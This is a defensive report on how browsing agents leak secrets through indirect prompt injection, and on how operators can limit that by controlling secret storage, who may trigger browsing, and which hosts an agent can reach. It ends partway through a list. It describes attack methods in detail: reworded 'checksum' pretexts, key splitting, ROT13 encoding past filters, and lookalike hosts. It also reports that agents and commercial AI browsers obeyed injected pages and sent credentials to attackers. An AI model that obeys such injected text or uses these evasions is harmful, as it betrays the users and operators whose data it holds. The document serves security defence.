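# Protecting browsing agents from data theft by prompt injection: where secrets are kept, who can start browsing, and which hosts are reachable

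## How a web page can make an agent leak data

A browsing agent is a language model that carries out tasks by opening web pages, and often by clicking, filling in forms and calling other tools. People use these agents to compare prices, book travel or summarise a link a colleague posted. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that installs and configures it. Strangers write most of the pages an agent opens, and a page can contain text that makes the model follow a stranger's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the injected instructions lead the agent to send private data to someone with no right to it, that is exfiltration. The user may still get the summary or price comparison they asked for.

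### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, a browsing agent works in a cycle. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes this cycle as sensing, planning and acting. The model responds to a user's request with a tool call, a short structured command such as "open this address". Software around the model carries out the command, downloads the page and converts it into a form the model can process, usually the page's text and structure and sometimes a screenshot. The software then adds this material to the context, which is all the input the model has at a given step. The model uses the updated context to produce either another tool call or a final answer. An agent may have only a few tools, such as ones for opening an address, extracting content, typing into a field and submitting a form.

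After a few turns of this cycle, the context holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, several web pages and the contents of any file the agent has opened. All of it can affect the next tool call. This is by design, because the agent has to act on what a page contains to follow a link to the second page of results or notice that an item is out of stock.

Page text can also enter the context without anyone asking the agent to read the page. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation. The preview includes the page's title and a description that human readers of the page never see. Including a link in a conversation can therefore be enough to put a stranger's text next to the user's instructions. The paper uses the term "context flattening" for combining text from sources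 with very different levels of authority into one undivided sequence.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from page text

SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the form's contents as data so that the database never runs them as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no way to mark text as data. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from data.

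Developers try to add the distinction by labelling each part of the context with its source, such as "user" or "tool", and training models to obey the first and only consult the second. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models follow these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages in each label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. They then gave the models text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output, as happens when a web page contains an injected command. Across four open models, the classifier still mostly identified the text as the user's. The models' internal activity reflected the style of the text, which an attacker controls, more than its label.

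Prompt injection is direct when the attacker sends the agent a message, and indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it even though the candidate never had access to the system. Any page that a browsing agent reads can carry instructions in the same way.

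People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its developer has forbidden. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the developer, but prompt injection harms the user or the operator, whose data the agent holds. Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as somebody else's concern.

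### How a request carries data out

Following a stranger's instructions does limited harm if the agent can't send data to anyone, but opening a web page can send data. A URL names a host, the server to contact, usually followed by a path and a query string, the part after the question mark. Opening a URL that ends in `/search?q=umbrellas` sends the word "umbrellas" to the server. The query string could also contain an email address, a line from a private document or a password.

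The server that receives a request sees the whole URL, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly record requested URLs in their logs. An attacker who runs a server therefore only needs to get the agent to request a URL on it with the private data in the path or query string, and can then read the data in the log. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server records the request even if it returns an error. Encryption doesn't prevent the theft, because it hides the URL from eavesdroppers along the way but not from the attacker's server.

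The user may see no sign of the leak. OpenAI explains that the request can happen in the background, when software loads an embedded image or prepares a link preview. In experiments by Lan and colleagues, a small open model leaked data in most runs. Its written answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so an operator who reviewed only the agent's chat replies would have missed nearly all of them.

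URLs are the simplest way to send data out, but there are others. An agent that can fill in forms can type the data into one on the attacker's site and submit it. An agent with a messaging tool can send the data to the attacker. Willison adds that an agent can leak data without making a request itself, by showing the user a link that contains the data and sends it to the attacker when clicked.

### Three conditions and a confused deputy

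Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally the lethal trifecta. An attacker can make an agent with all three steal data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Even if an agent reads a hostile page, it cannot leak secrets that it doesn't hold or has no way to send out.

Browsing supplies two of the three at once. Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet* treats it as two separate weaknesses because it lets an outsider's instructions in and lets data out when the agent visits a site the outsider controls. Operators tend to supply the third, private data, because an agent with access to accounts and files is more useful. Mudryi and colleagues list login credentials, session tokens (the codes that keep a browser logged in) and API keys (passwords that one program uses with another) among the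 things browsing agents routinely handle. They built a working demonstration in which web content led Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, to give up credentials.

An old idea in computer security explains why an agent's permissions offer so little protection. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

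Every permission check in the story worked as intended. The problem, in Hardy's account, is that the compiler has authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's request, and "has no way to keep them apart". The compiler is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. A browsing agent closely fits this description, because its operator has given it the right to open files and contact websites, and a web page determines what it uses that right for.

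Hardy could repair the compiler by making it specify whose authority it was using for each file it opened, but a language model cannot do this reliably because it has no reliable record of which text prompted which action. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. This assumption is pessimistic for any single page but sensible for deciding what an agent should be able to reach.

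### What "no built-in defence" means

Software could stop a leak by keeping instructions separate from content in the agent's input, or by checking the agent's requests before sending them. In this report, an agent has no built-in defence if its software does neither reliably. Operators usually cannot retrain the model or rewrite the program, so they have to rely on configuring what the agent can read, who can use it and where it can connect.

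OpenClaw, an agent platform that links a model to chat services such as Slack and WhatsApp, has defences for both the pages an agent fetches and the requests it sends. It wraps fetched pages in markers and adds a security notice. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of the project's catalogue of threats, says the strongest current models largely respect the markers, but describes the wrapping as "soft guidance an adaptive attacker can erode". The fetch tool also refuses addresses on internal networks, which protects the operator's other machines from probing but doesn't stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's server on the public internet. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* rates the remaining risk of theft through that tool as high, because "arbitrary external URLs remain permitted", and recommends a list of allowed URLs.

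ChatGPT, by contrast, checks URLs before its agent loads them. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. The agent may automatically load any URL already in the index, since an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other URL, the software either directs the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI promises protection only against quiet leaks through the URL itself and does not claim that the pages are safe to read.

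Vendors can add such checks to their own products, and often do so after a researcher reports a leak. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products between 2023 and 2025, and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got data out of all six AI browsing tools it tested, and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem. An operator who assembles an agent from separate tools has no single vendor to fix the leak, because one tool reads the files, another fetches pages, and neither maker is responsible for the combination.

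### A team assistant and its chain of links

Suppose a team adds an assistant to its chat channel, and anyone in the channel can ask it to look something up on the web. The assistant keeps project notes in a workspace folder so it can answer questions about earlier decisions, and the same folder holds an API key for the team's project tracker. The channel now includes two contractors and someone from a client. The software has no built-in defence against prompt injection.

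A contractor in the channel makes a routine request for a summary of a supplier's page and posts the link. An attacker has planted instructions in the page. The assistant fetches the page and follows the instructions. It opens the file with the key and sends the key to the attacker's server in the query string of a request. It then posts a good summary of the supplier's products.

This leak depends on five links, and the operator's three controls act on different ones.

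| Link | In the team's channel | Control that cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone starts a task | The contractor asks for a summary | Limiting who can make the agent browse |
| The agent reads a hostile page | The planted instructions enter the context | None directly, though limiting hosts reduces the number of pages it can open |
| The secret is within reach | The key is in a folder the agent can open | Keeping secrets where the agent cannot read them |
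| A request leaves | The agent contacts the attacker's server | Limiting which hosts the agent can contact |
| The attacker receives the data | The server's log records the key | None, because the server belongs to the attacker |

Moving the key out of agent-readable storage (any place whose contents the agent can bring into its context) prevents the agent from sending it, even if the planted instructions take over the agent. The notes are harder to protect this way because the assistant has to read them to do its job.

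Trigger authorisation, the rules for whose messages or events may start the agent, blocks the first step of the attack. Under the defaults described in OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and groups must be on an approved list, so an assistant that is open to everyone is often the operator's own choice. But if the team in the example barred the contractor, a permanent employee could still post the same link. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that even an agent with a single authorised user is exposed to every page that user sends it to.

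An egress allow-list breaks the fourth link by letting the agent contact only listed hosts. It takes effect after the injection has succeeded, so it does not depend on the model's judgement. The drawback is that an assistant meant to look up whatever people ask about cannot reach hosts that are not on the list.

An attacker who is already in the channel needs no web page or outside server. They can ask the assistant for the contents of the notes or the key and read the answer in the chat. OpenClaw warns in its guidance on shared Slack workspaces that if an agent holds sensitive credentials or files, any permitted sender can potentially extract them through the agent's tools. An egress allow-list does not block a reply posted in the channel, so protection depends on who the team allows to use the assistant and what it lets the assistant read.

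## Why instructions and filters do not stop the leak

Some defences against prompt injection depend on a model or a filter recognising an attack, and researchers have repeatedly got past them by changing how the attack looks. The easiest is to tell the agent to ignore injected commands. An operator can add a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that web pages are information and never commands, or wrap each page in markers that label it untrusted. They can also scan outgoing requests for anything that looks like a password, or switch to a model whose developer trained it to resist injection. These measures are attractive because the agent keeps access to all its files, tools and websites.

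### Warnings in the prompt

Lan and colleagues tested warnings on an agent running qwen2.5:7b, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop. The agent's context held a fake API key, and in every run a user asked it to summarize a web page. The page contained a plain instruction to send the key to a server the researchers controlled. They placed the instruction in the page's title, its hidden description, its body or the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the key left in one request or in four pieces.

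The researchers ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, and the agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of them (88%). It never contacted that server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the injected text caused the leaks. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply showed no sign of the leak, so the researchers counted requests arriving at the server instead of judging the replies.

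They then tested defences against one version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the page body and the agent sent the key out in a single request. Each row below covers 30 runs.

| Defence | What it does | Agent tried to send the key | Key got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | Tells the model never to follow instructions from web content | 67% | 67% |
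| Delimiter tags | Mark the page's text as untrusted data | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt and tags together | | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allow-list | Refuses every host except four | 100% | 0% |
| Address filter | Refuses bare IP addresses, suspicious domain endings and paths with words such as "steal" | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | Refuses URLs with words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Randomness filter | Refuses URL values that look like random characters | 0% | 0% |
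| All of the above | | 0% | 0% |

The hardened system prompt (the operator's standing instructions plus a security policy) prevented a third of the leaks. The tags alone did nothing. Adding them to the policy prevented three more leaks in 30 runs, which could easily be chance. OpenClaw reports better results from similar markers with the strongest models. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, write that an attacker can put delimiters in the page too and claim that the page's instructions have priority, which is a reason to distrust such markers with any model.

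The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. The key was already in the context, so the agent didn't have to find it, and the original system prompt explained only how to call tools. But the injected instructions were simple and undisguised, and Lan and colleagues expect a more skilled attacker to do better.

The allow-list achieved its perfect score against a domain, evil-collector.net, that the researchers deliberately chose because no sensible operator would list it. The result confirms that software can refuse an unlisted host even when the model tries to contact it every time. It does not show what happens when the attacker can receive data through a listed host.

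### The same leak in different words

More capable models ignore a blunt instruction to send a secret to a stranger. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether they also ignore a politer one. Each agent held a canary, a fake secret planted so that any leak can be detected, and its policy allowed it to send the canary to only one trusted host. The agent had to summarise a page. Its tools only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing left the machine. An attack counted as successful if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean version of the page and leaked it when it read the poisoned one.

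The researchers first tried ten openly worded kinds of attack, including direct orders, hidden text and fake urgent messages from an IT department. GPT-4o did not leak the secret in any of 200 trials. They then rewrote one kind of attack so that it no longer looked like a request for the secret. In some versions, the secret became a routine technical field, such as a checksum or a configuration value, which the agent had to fill in to finish its task. In others, the attacker's server had a name resembling the trusted host's. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of these trials overall, and in every trial with the two strongest versions.

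| Model | Ten openly worded attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current model. They also vary between runs, and an identical test of GPT-4o gave 40% on one run and 32% on another. The gap between the columns is more likely to hold for current models. A tester who had tried only the first set of attacks would have concluded that GPT-4o was safe.

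To check whether the reworded attacks worked by overriding the model's confidentiality policy, Rahman and Kim deleted the policy and reran the attacks. GPT-4o still ignored all the blunt attacks, and its leak rate on the reworded ones rose only from 32% to 38%, well within the variation between runs. The policy had made little difference. Their explanation is that the model ignores a blunt demand because it looks unrelated to the task, and follows a reworded one because it looks like part of the task. The page's wording mattered more than the operator's rules, and the agent never sent the secret when the page described it as a credential.

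A broader policy did work. When the researchers listed the forbidden actions (signing, encoding, logging and so on) and banned sending the secret "in any form", GPT-4o leaked in none of 120 trials. When the policy still listed specific actions but left out those three words, the model leaked in 39 of 80. An operator could reasonably add the longer policy, since it adds only one sentence. But its success depended on a phrase nobody would have guessed was important, and the researchers had no new working attack to test it against.

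The researchers used a separate model only to check each page for instructions to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. It caught all 80 reworded attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. However, they treat the 100% detection rate as an upper limit because the model's prompt described exactly the behaviour they were looking for. They also cite earlier work in which attackers defeated detectors by designing injections to evade them as well.

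### How much effort rewording takes

To measure how hard it is to reword the attack successfully, Rahman and Kim wrote five new versions of the page that presented the secret as a checksum and tried each ten times on GPT-4o. Some versions never worked, others always did, and the average success rate was 52%. Because an attacker can try several versions and keep the best one, they also calculated that the chance of success rises to 82% with two versions and 96% with three.

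Those odds apply to an attacker who already knows a trick that works. The researchers also wrote 13 pages with new pretexts, and none produced a leak in 130 trials. When they took the successful checksum page and changed only the field's name and purpose, using arbitrary identifiers, the agent leaked in 10 of 40 trials. Finding the first working page was therefore harder than adapting it, and once someone publishes such a page, others can adapt it with little effort.

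This makes it hard for an operator to test a defence by trying a few attacks. Thirteen failed attacks in a row would look reassuring, yet the same model leaked every time it read a page with a more effective attack.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions. SecAlign, a defence published in 2025, shows the model pairs of answers, one that follows an injection and one that ignores it, and trains it to prefer the second. It also feeds untrusted text to the model through a separate input channel. Rahman and Kim ran an agent on a SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B and gave it the reworded attacks. It leaked in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21% for the ordinary model in the same set-up and 39% for the ordinary model with the separate channel but not the special training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the researchers don't rank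 the three.

The training had worked on the kind of attack it was designed for. When a page told the model to disregard its instructions and print a particular word, the ordinary model obeyed 20 times out of 20 and the SecAlign model never did. But SecAlign's developers trained it to answer text prompts, and guarding a secret in an agent with tools is a different use. Operators often take a model that scored well on someone else's test and put it to a new use like this.

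*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, October 2025) made a wider comparison and found very large differences between models. Its test system was a company assistant that could search an internal knowledge base and fetch web pages. A user asked the assistant to summarise a blog post, which contained instructions in white text on a white background to look up a secret about a project and send it out through the same web tool. Each model faced 1,068 attacks, made from 89 templates in 12 versions each, including the original.

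Grok 4 leaked the secret 72.4% of the time. The next most vulnerable models leaked it just under 30% of the time, and several, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never did. Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model leaked more often than its 32-billion one (28% against 8%), but the larger of two Hermes models leaked less often than the smaller. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores, so Rall and colleagues attribute the results to the companies' training. OpenAI, for example, trains its models on conflicts between instructions of different priority, including instructions that arrive through tools.

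The choice of model matters a great deal, and an operator who can choose freely should avoid one that leaks most of the time. The zeros are harder to interpret because several of the most effective templates had been public since 2023, and developers can train against known attacks. Disguising the attacks, for example by translating or encoding them, mostly made them weaker because the models could no longer follow them. Neither the templates nor the disguises test the kind of rewording that took GPT-4o from 0% to 40%.

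### Filters on outgoing data

If the model can't reliably detect an attack, a software filter might detect the secret as it leaves. Companies have long used such filters, called data loss prevention, to stop employees from emailing out card numbers or customer records.

In the table of defences above, both content filters let nothing through, but this is weak evidence because the agent also *tried* to send the key much less often with the filters on: in 23% of runs with the keyword filter and in none with the randomness filter. A filter that inspects a request after the model has written it shouldn't change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values when the filter was active, but they don't describe how the model could have known the filter was there. The address filter's test was easier than real use would be, because its list of banned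 words included "collect", which appeared in the attacker's address.

The same researchers showed how an attacker can avoid a filter that looks for a complete key. The injected instructions told the agent to cut the key into four pieces and send each in a separate request, so the attacker could rejoin them later. A four-character piece looks like the meaningless codes that websites put in their URLs. The attack worked less often this way. The agent sent data out in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when told to send the key whole. But the first request contained recognisable secret data in only 26% of runs, down from 97%. The size of that drop is uncertain, because the paper gives an even lower figure for the first three requests together, which is impossible by its own definition. More capable models should lose less reliability on the extra steps.

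Encoding can also get a secret past a filter. Rahman and Kim built a filter that held a copy of the secret and blocked any request carrying it to an untrusted host. They then changed the injected instructions so that in most trials GPT-4o disguised the secret before sending it, for instance by reversing it. The agent leaked in 57% of trials without the filter and in 50% with it, and the reversed secret got through every time.

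They improved the filter to undo all these disguises before checking, and the leaks stopped. Then they tried three encodings that they hadn't built it to undo. One was ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. It got past the improved filter in every trial. The other two produced no leaks with or without the filter.

An attacker can get past the filter with any encoding that the model can perform and the filter's designer didn't anticipate. GPT-4o could correctly apply five of the six encodings the researchers asked about. The designer could easily add ROT13 to the filter, but the attacker could just as easily switch to another encoding.

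Filters can also block only what they can recognize. An operator can give a filter a copy of an API key to match, but a team's project notes have no fixed form, and an agent can leak their substance in a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. These experiments also do not show how often a filter would block legitimate work. Rahman and Kim's secret was an artificial string that never appears in ordinary text, and they point out that this made false alarms almost impossible.

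### Why the allow-list and the split agent score zero

Two defences in Rahman and Kim's experiments stopped every reworded attack and every encoding. One was an allow-list that permitted only the trusted host. The other split the agent into a planner, which chose the actions without access to the page, and a reader, which summarised the page without access to the secret.

Both zeros follow largely from the design. Rahman and Kim counted a request as a leak only if it sent the secret to a host other than the trusted one, and the allow-list blocks all such requests. In the split agent, instructions on the page reach only the reader, which does not have the secret. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this and describe the planner's one slip in 100 trials as more informative than the zeros.

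A result that holds by construction is still useful to an operator because it doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker writes. But the allow-list's protection depends on the software that enforces it and the hosts that are on it, and it blocks legitimate requests to all other hosts. The split agent produced a usable summary for nine of ten clean pages, but summarising is an easy case because the planner can decide what to do without knowing what the page contains. An agent that has to choose its next step from what it reads would lose more of its usefulness.

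The agents in these experiments also took only one action each, so the experiments did not test what happens when software refuses a request and the model can try another way.

### Tests of commercial products

A finished product may have defences that its underlying model lacks. Rahman and Kim gave ChatGPT a fake secret in the conversation, then asked it to summarise several of their reworded pages, which they had put on the public web. It resisted in all 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's API, had leaked in up to 100% of trials with the same kinds of page.

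The test didn't show why ChatGPT leaked no secrets in 48 trials. ChatGPT might have been using a different model, stricter instructions or a filter on incoming pages. The test also counted only secrets that appeared in ChatGPT's reply, where they are easiest to catch, and didn't cover secrets sent out in a request. Even for replies, zero leaks in 48 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Still, the result suggests that leak rates for bare models may not apply to products. Operators who build their own agents should expect the bare model's weaknesses.

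LayerX's test of six AI browsers and plugins in June 2026 had the opposite outcome. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page LayerX built with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two making five. Once the agent accepted that the usual rules didn't apply, it was instructed to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the browser was already logged in, and the agent copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. All six tools did this, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension.

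LayerX used credentials in a harmless test file to show that the attack could work, so its result gives no success rate. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. According to LayerX, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies did not reply. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the following month, four research teams broke AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days.

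### How current models score

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than the ones tested in these academic experiments. Their developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but measure them so differently that the percentages are hard to compare.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports an attack success rate of about 1% for its Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker was an adaptive program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic writes that 1% "still represents meaningful risk". VentureBeat has collected the company's figures for later models, and The Decoder reports those for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The most recent figures for OpenAI's models are in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and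 Agent Risks*, which covers an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card.

| Model | What the developer tested | What the percentage counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent that operates a computer through its screen | Success by the 1st attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| | | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with | VentureBeat |
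| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser agent, with the model reasoning before it acts | Successful attempts | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Successful attacks | 0% | The Decoder |
| | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (August 2026) | Instructions hidden in material that agents process, such as web pages, emails and files | Successful attempts, averaged | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | TechRepublic |

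Both companies have released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, so these figures are slightly out of date.

Anthropic's safeguards account for much of the difference. Turning them on cut Opus 4.8's rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. They include classifiers, which are separate models that scan incoming content for injections, and Anthropic pairs these with its own browser extension. An operator who connects Opus 4.8 to a different browsing tool can't assume the classifiers are included, and without them the 31.5% figure is more relevant.

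The attacker's skill matters just as much. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections automatically and compared it with human testers in attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, so human testing alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly safe.

Developers then train new models against the attacks such tools find. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one type of direct attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newest model as of July 2026 also scored above 97% on several of the company's indirect-injection tests for browsing and developer tools. This is progress, but with scores this high, those tests can no longer reveal much about the remaining weaknesses.

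Opus 5's 0% is the best result in the table. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher in practice, because attackers look for whatever the tests left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that in its alignment tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies here.

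### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attack that rarely works can still succeed because the attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, that chance is 63% if *p* is 1% and 39% if *p* is 0.5%. If *p* is 3.77%, the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance passes 50% on the 19th attempt.

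Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, an attack that succeeds 17.8% of the time, as with Opus 4.6, would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts. In Anthropic's test, it took 200. Some situations are probably easy to exploit while others resist almost everything, so repeating a failed attack on the same target helps less than it would if attempts were independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats the same attack, and varying the wording can quickly raise the chance of success, as it did against GPT-4o, where three rewordings gave a 96% chance.

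An operator's agent faces an attempt only when it reads a hostile page, and most pages aren't hostile, so an assistant that opens 100 ordinary supplier pages may not face a single attack. But an attacker can plant instructions on a page that many agents visit, without targeting any particular one. If 1,000 agents read that page and each resists 99% of attacks, the attacker can expect about ten leaks, whether or not the attempts are independent. A stolen API key works until its owner notices and replaces it.

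## Keeping passwords and keys where the agent cannot read them

Moving secrets out of the agent's reach protects them even if the model follows every injected instruction. Finding every copy is the hard part, because ordinary software copies secrets to places operators rarely think about.

### Where an agent can find secrets

Secrets reach the agent most directly through the chat. When someone pastes an API key into a message, the key enters the agent's context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how it then spreads to the conversation history, logs, memory stores, error messages and any code the agent writes. Deleting the original message does not remove those copies.

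Developers also often keep API keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that an agent and every command it runs inherit whatever keys the user's shell loads at start-up. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of a fleet of healthcare agents found keys in shell start-up files, workspace folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could open.

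OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* gives an unusually full list of where one platform stores sensitive data. OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, keeps its data in a folder named `.openclaw`, and the project tells operators to assume that anything in that folder may contain secrets. OpenClaw treats the agent's workspace, which includes its memory files, as a separate folder.

| Place | Where it is in OpenClaw | What it can contain |
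|---|---|---|
| Prompt and chat | The agent's context | Keys that people paste |
| Settings | `openclaw.json` and `.env` files | Access tokens and API keys |
| Account credentials | The `credentials` folder and two databases | WhatsApp logins, keys for model providers, tokens for connected services |
| Environment variables | Values that the Gateway passes to commands | API keys |
| Session transcripts | The agent's database and session files | Private messages, file contents, command output, pasted secrets |
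| Logs | The Gateway's logs | Errors, URLs and summaries of tool use |
| Long-term memory | Memory files in the workspace | Anything the agent has noted down |
| Sandbox folders | The `sandboxes` folder | Copies of files the agent has read or written |
| Browser | The profile the agent's browser uses | Saved passwords and logged-in sessions |

The agent can read these places only if it has a tool that can reach them, such as a file reader or a command shell. OpenClaw recommends file permissions that let only the owner's account open the files, but an agent whose shell runs under that account can open them too. OpenClaw also strips recognisable secrets from logs and transcripts, but warns that transcripts can still include pasted secrets.

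Add-ons can move a secret from a safe place into the agent's context. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They ran suspicious ones in an isolated environment with fake credentials and found 520 that exposed credentials, about 3% of the sample. Most did so by accident, and debug messages caused 73.5% of the accidental problems. For example, a developer might add a line that prints a key while testing. This does little harm in an ordinary program, but agent software feeds printed output back to the model. In 76.3% of cases, the researchers could find the leak only by comparing the skill's description with its code, so an operator who skims just one of them would probably miss it.

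An agent can read a key from the screen as well as from a file. Anthropic notes that its Chrome extension takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. If one of those tabs shows a settings page with an API key, the model can read the key.

### Four places to put a key

Most agents need some credentials to be useful, so the operator has to store them somewhere. The options below are ordered from weakest to strongest. A hijacked agent is one that is following injected instructions.

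| Where the key is | How a hijacked agent could get it |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | Copy it from the context |
| In a file or variable that the agent's shell can read | Open the file or run a command, then copy it |
| In a separate tool process | Trick the tool into revealing it, or read the tool's settings if they are within reach |
| In a credential proxy | Trick the proxy into sending it to the wrong place, or get a permitted service to send it back |

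In Lan and colleagues' tests, the key was in the agent's context from the start. Moving a key to a file adds only one step to the attack, because injected instructions can also tell the agent to read the file. Code that the agent writes can take the key too. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that such code can use any files and credentials available in its environment.

Encrypting the file may not help either. The documentation for agent-browser, a command-line browser for AI agents, describes an encrypted store where each login has a name the agent can use to refer to it. This keeps passwords out of the model's context in normal use. But unless the operator supplies an encryption key, the program generates one and saves it on the same machine. An agent with a shell under the same account could open both the key file and the encrypted logins.

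OpenClaw lets operators replace a key in its settings with a reference, which the Gateway looks up when it starts. This removes one copy of the key, but OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* warns that file or shell tools can still read any plaintext copy left on disk, and that the real value stays in the Gateway's memory. It advises operators to consider the switch to references complete only when they have removed the old copies, an audit command finds none, and isolation or an external proxy protects any credentials that references don't support.

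A separate tool process holds the key and offers the agent a few specific actions, such as "look up this task". Anthropic recommends running such a tool outside the agent's security boundary, where the agent's file and shell tools cannot reach it. The boundary matters more than the separate process, because the key may still be stored where the agent can read it. OpenClaw, for example, lets operators write a tool's key in plaintext in the main settings file, where a shell could find it.

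A credential proxy also belongs outside the boundary, but it handles web requests instead of specific actions. Programs inside the boundary send their requests through the proxy, which adds the right key before forwarding them. One proxy can serve many programs, keep all the keys in one place, and log their use. The difference between a well-isolated tool and a proxy is smaller than the ranking suggests. Both hide the key, and a tool that offers only two harmless actions can restrict a hijacked agent more tightly than a proxy that forwards any request to a service.

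### Placeholder substitution, step by step

Some proxies attach a key to every request for a particular host. Anthropic does this for Claude Code's cloud sessions, where the agent sends a request without a key and a proxy outside its virtual machine adds one. Other proxies give the agent a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands in for the key. This suits existing programs that won't run unless they find something in the usual variable. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* sets out one such system, which operators have to turn on themselves:

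1. The operator saves the key in a protected store and names the exact hosts that may receive it. If the agent finds that it needs a new key, it can ask for one, and the operator types the value into a masked prompt that bypasses the chat.
2. When the agent runs a command, OpenClaw puts a placeholder in the environment variable that would normally hold the key.
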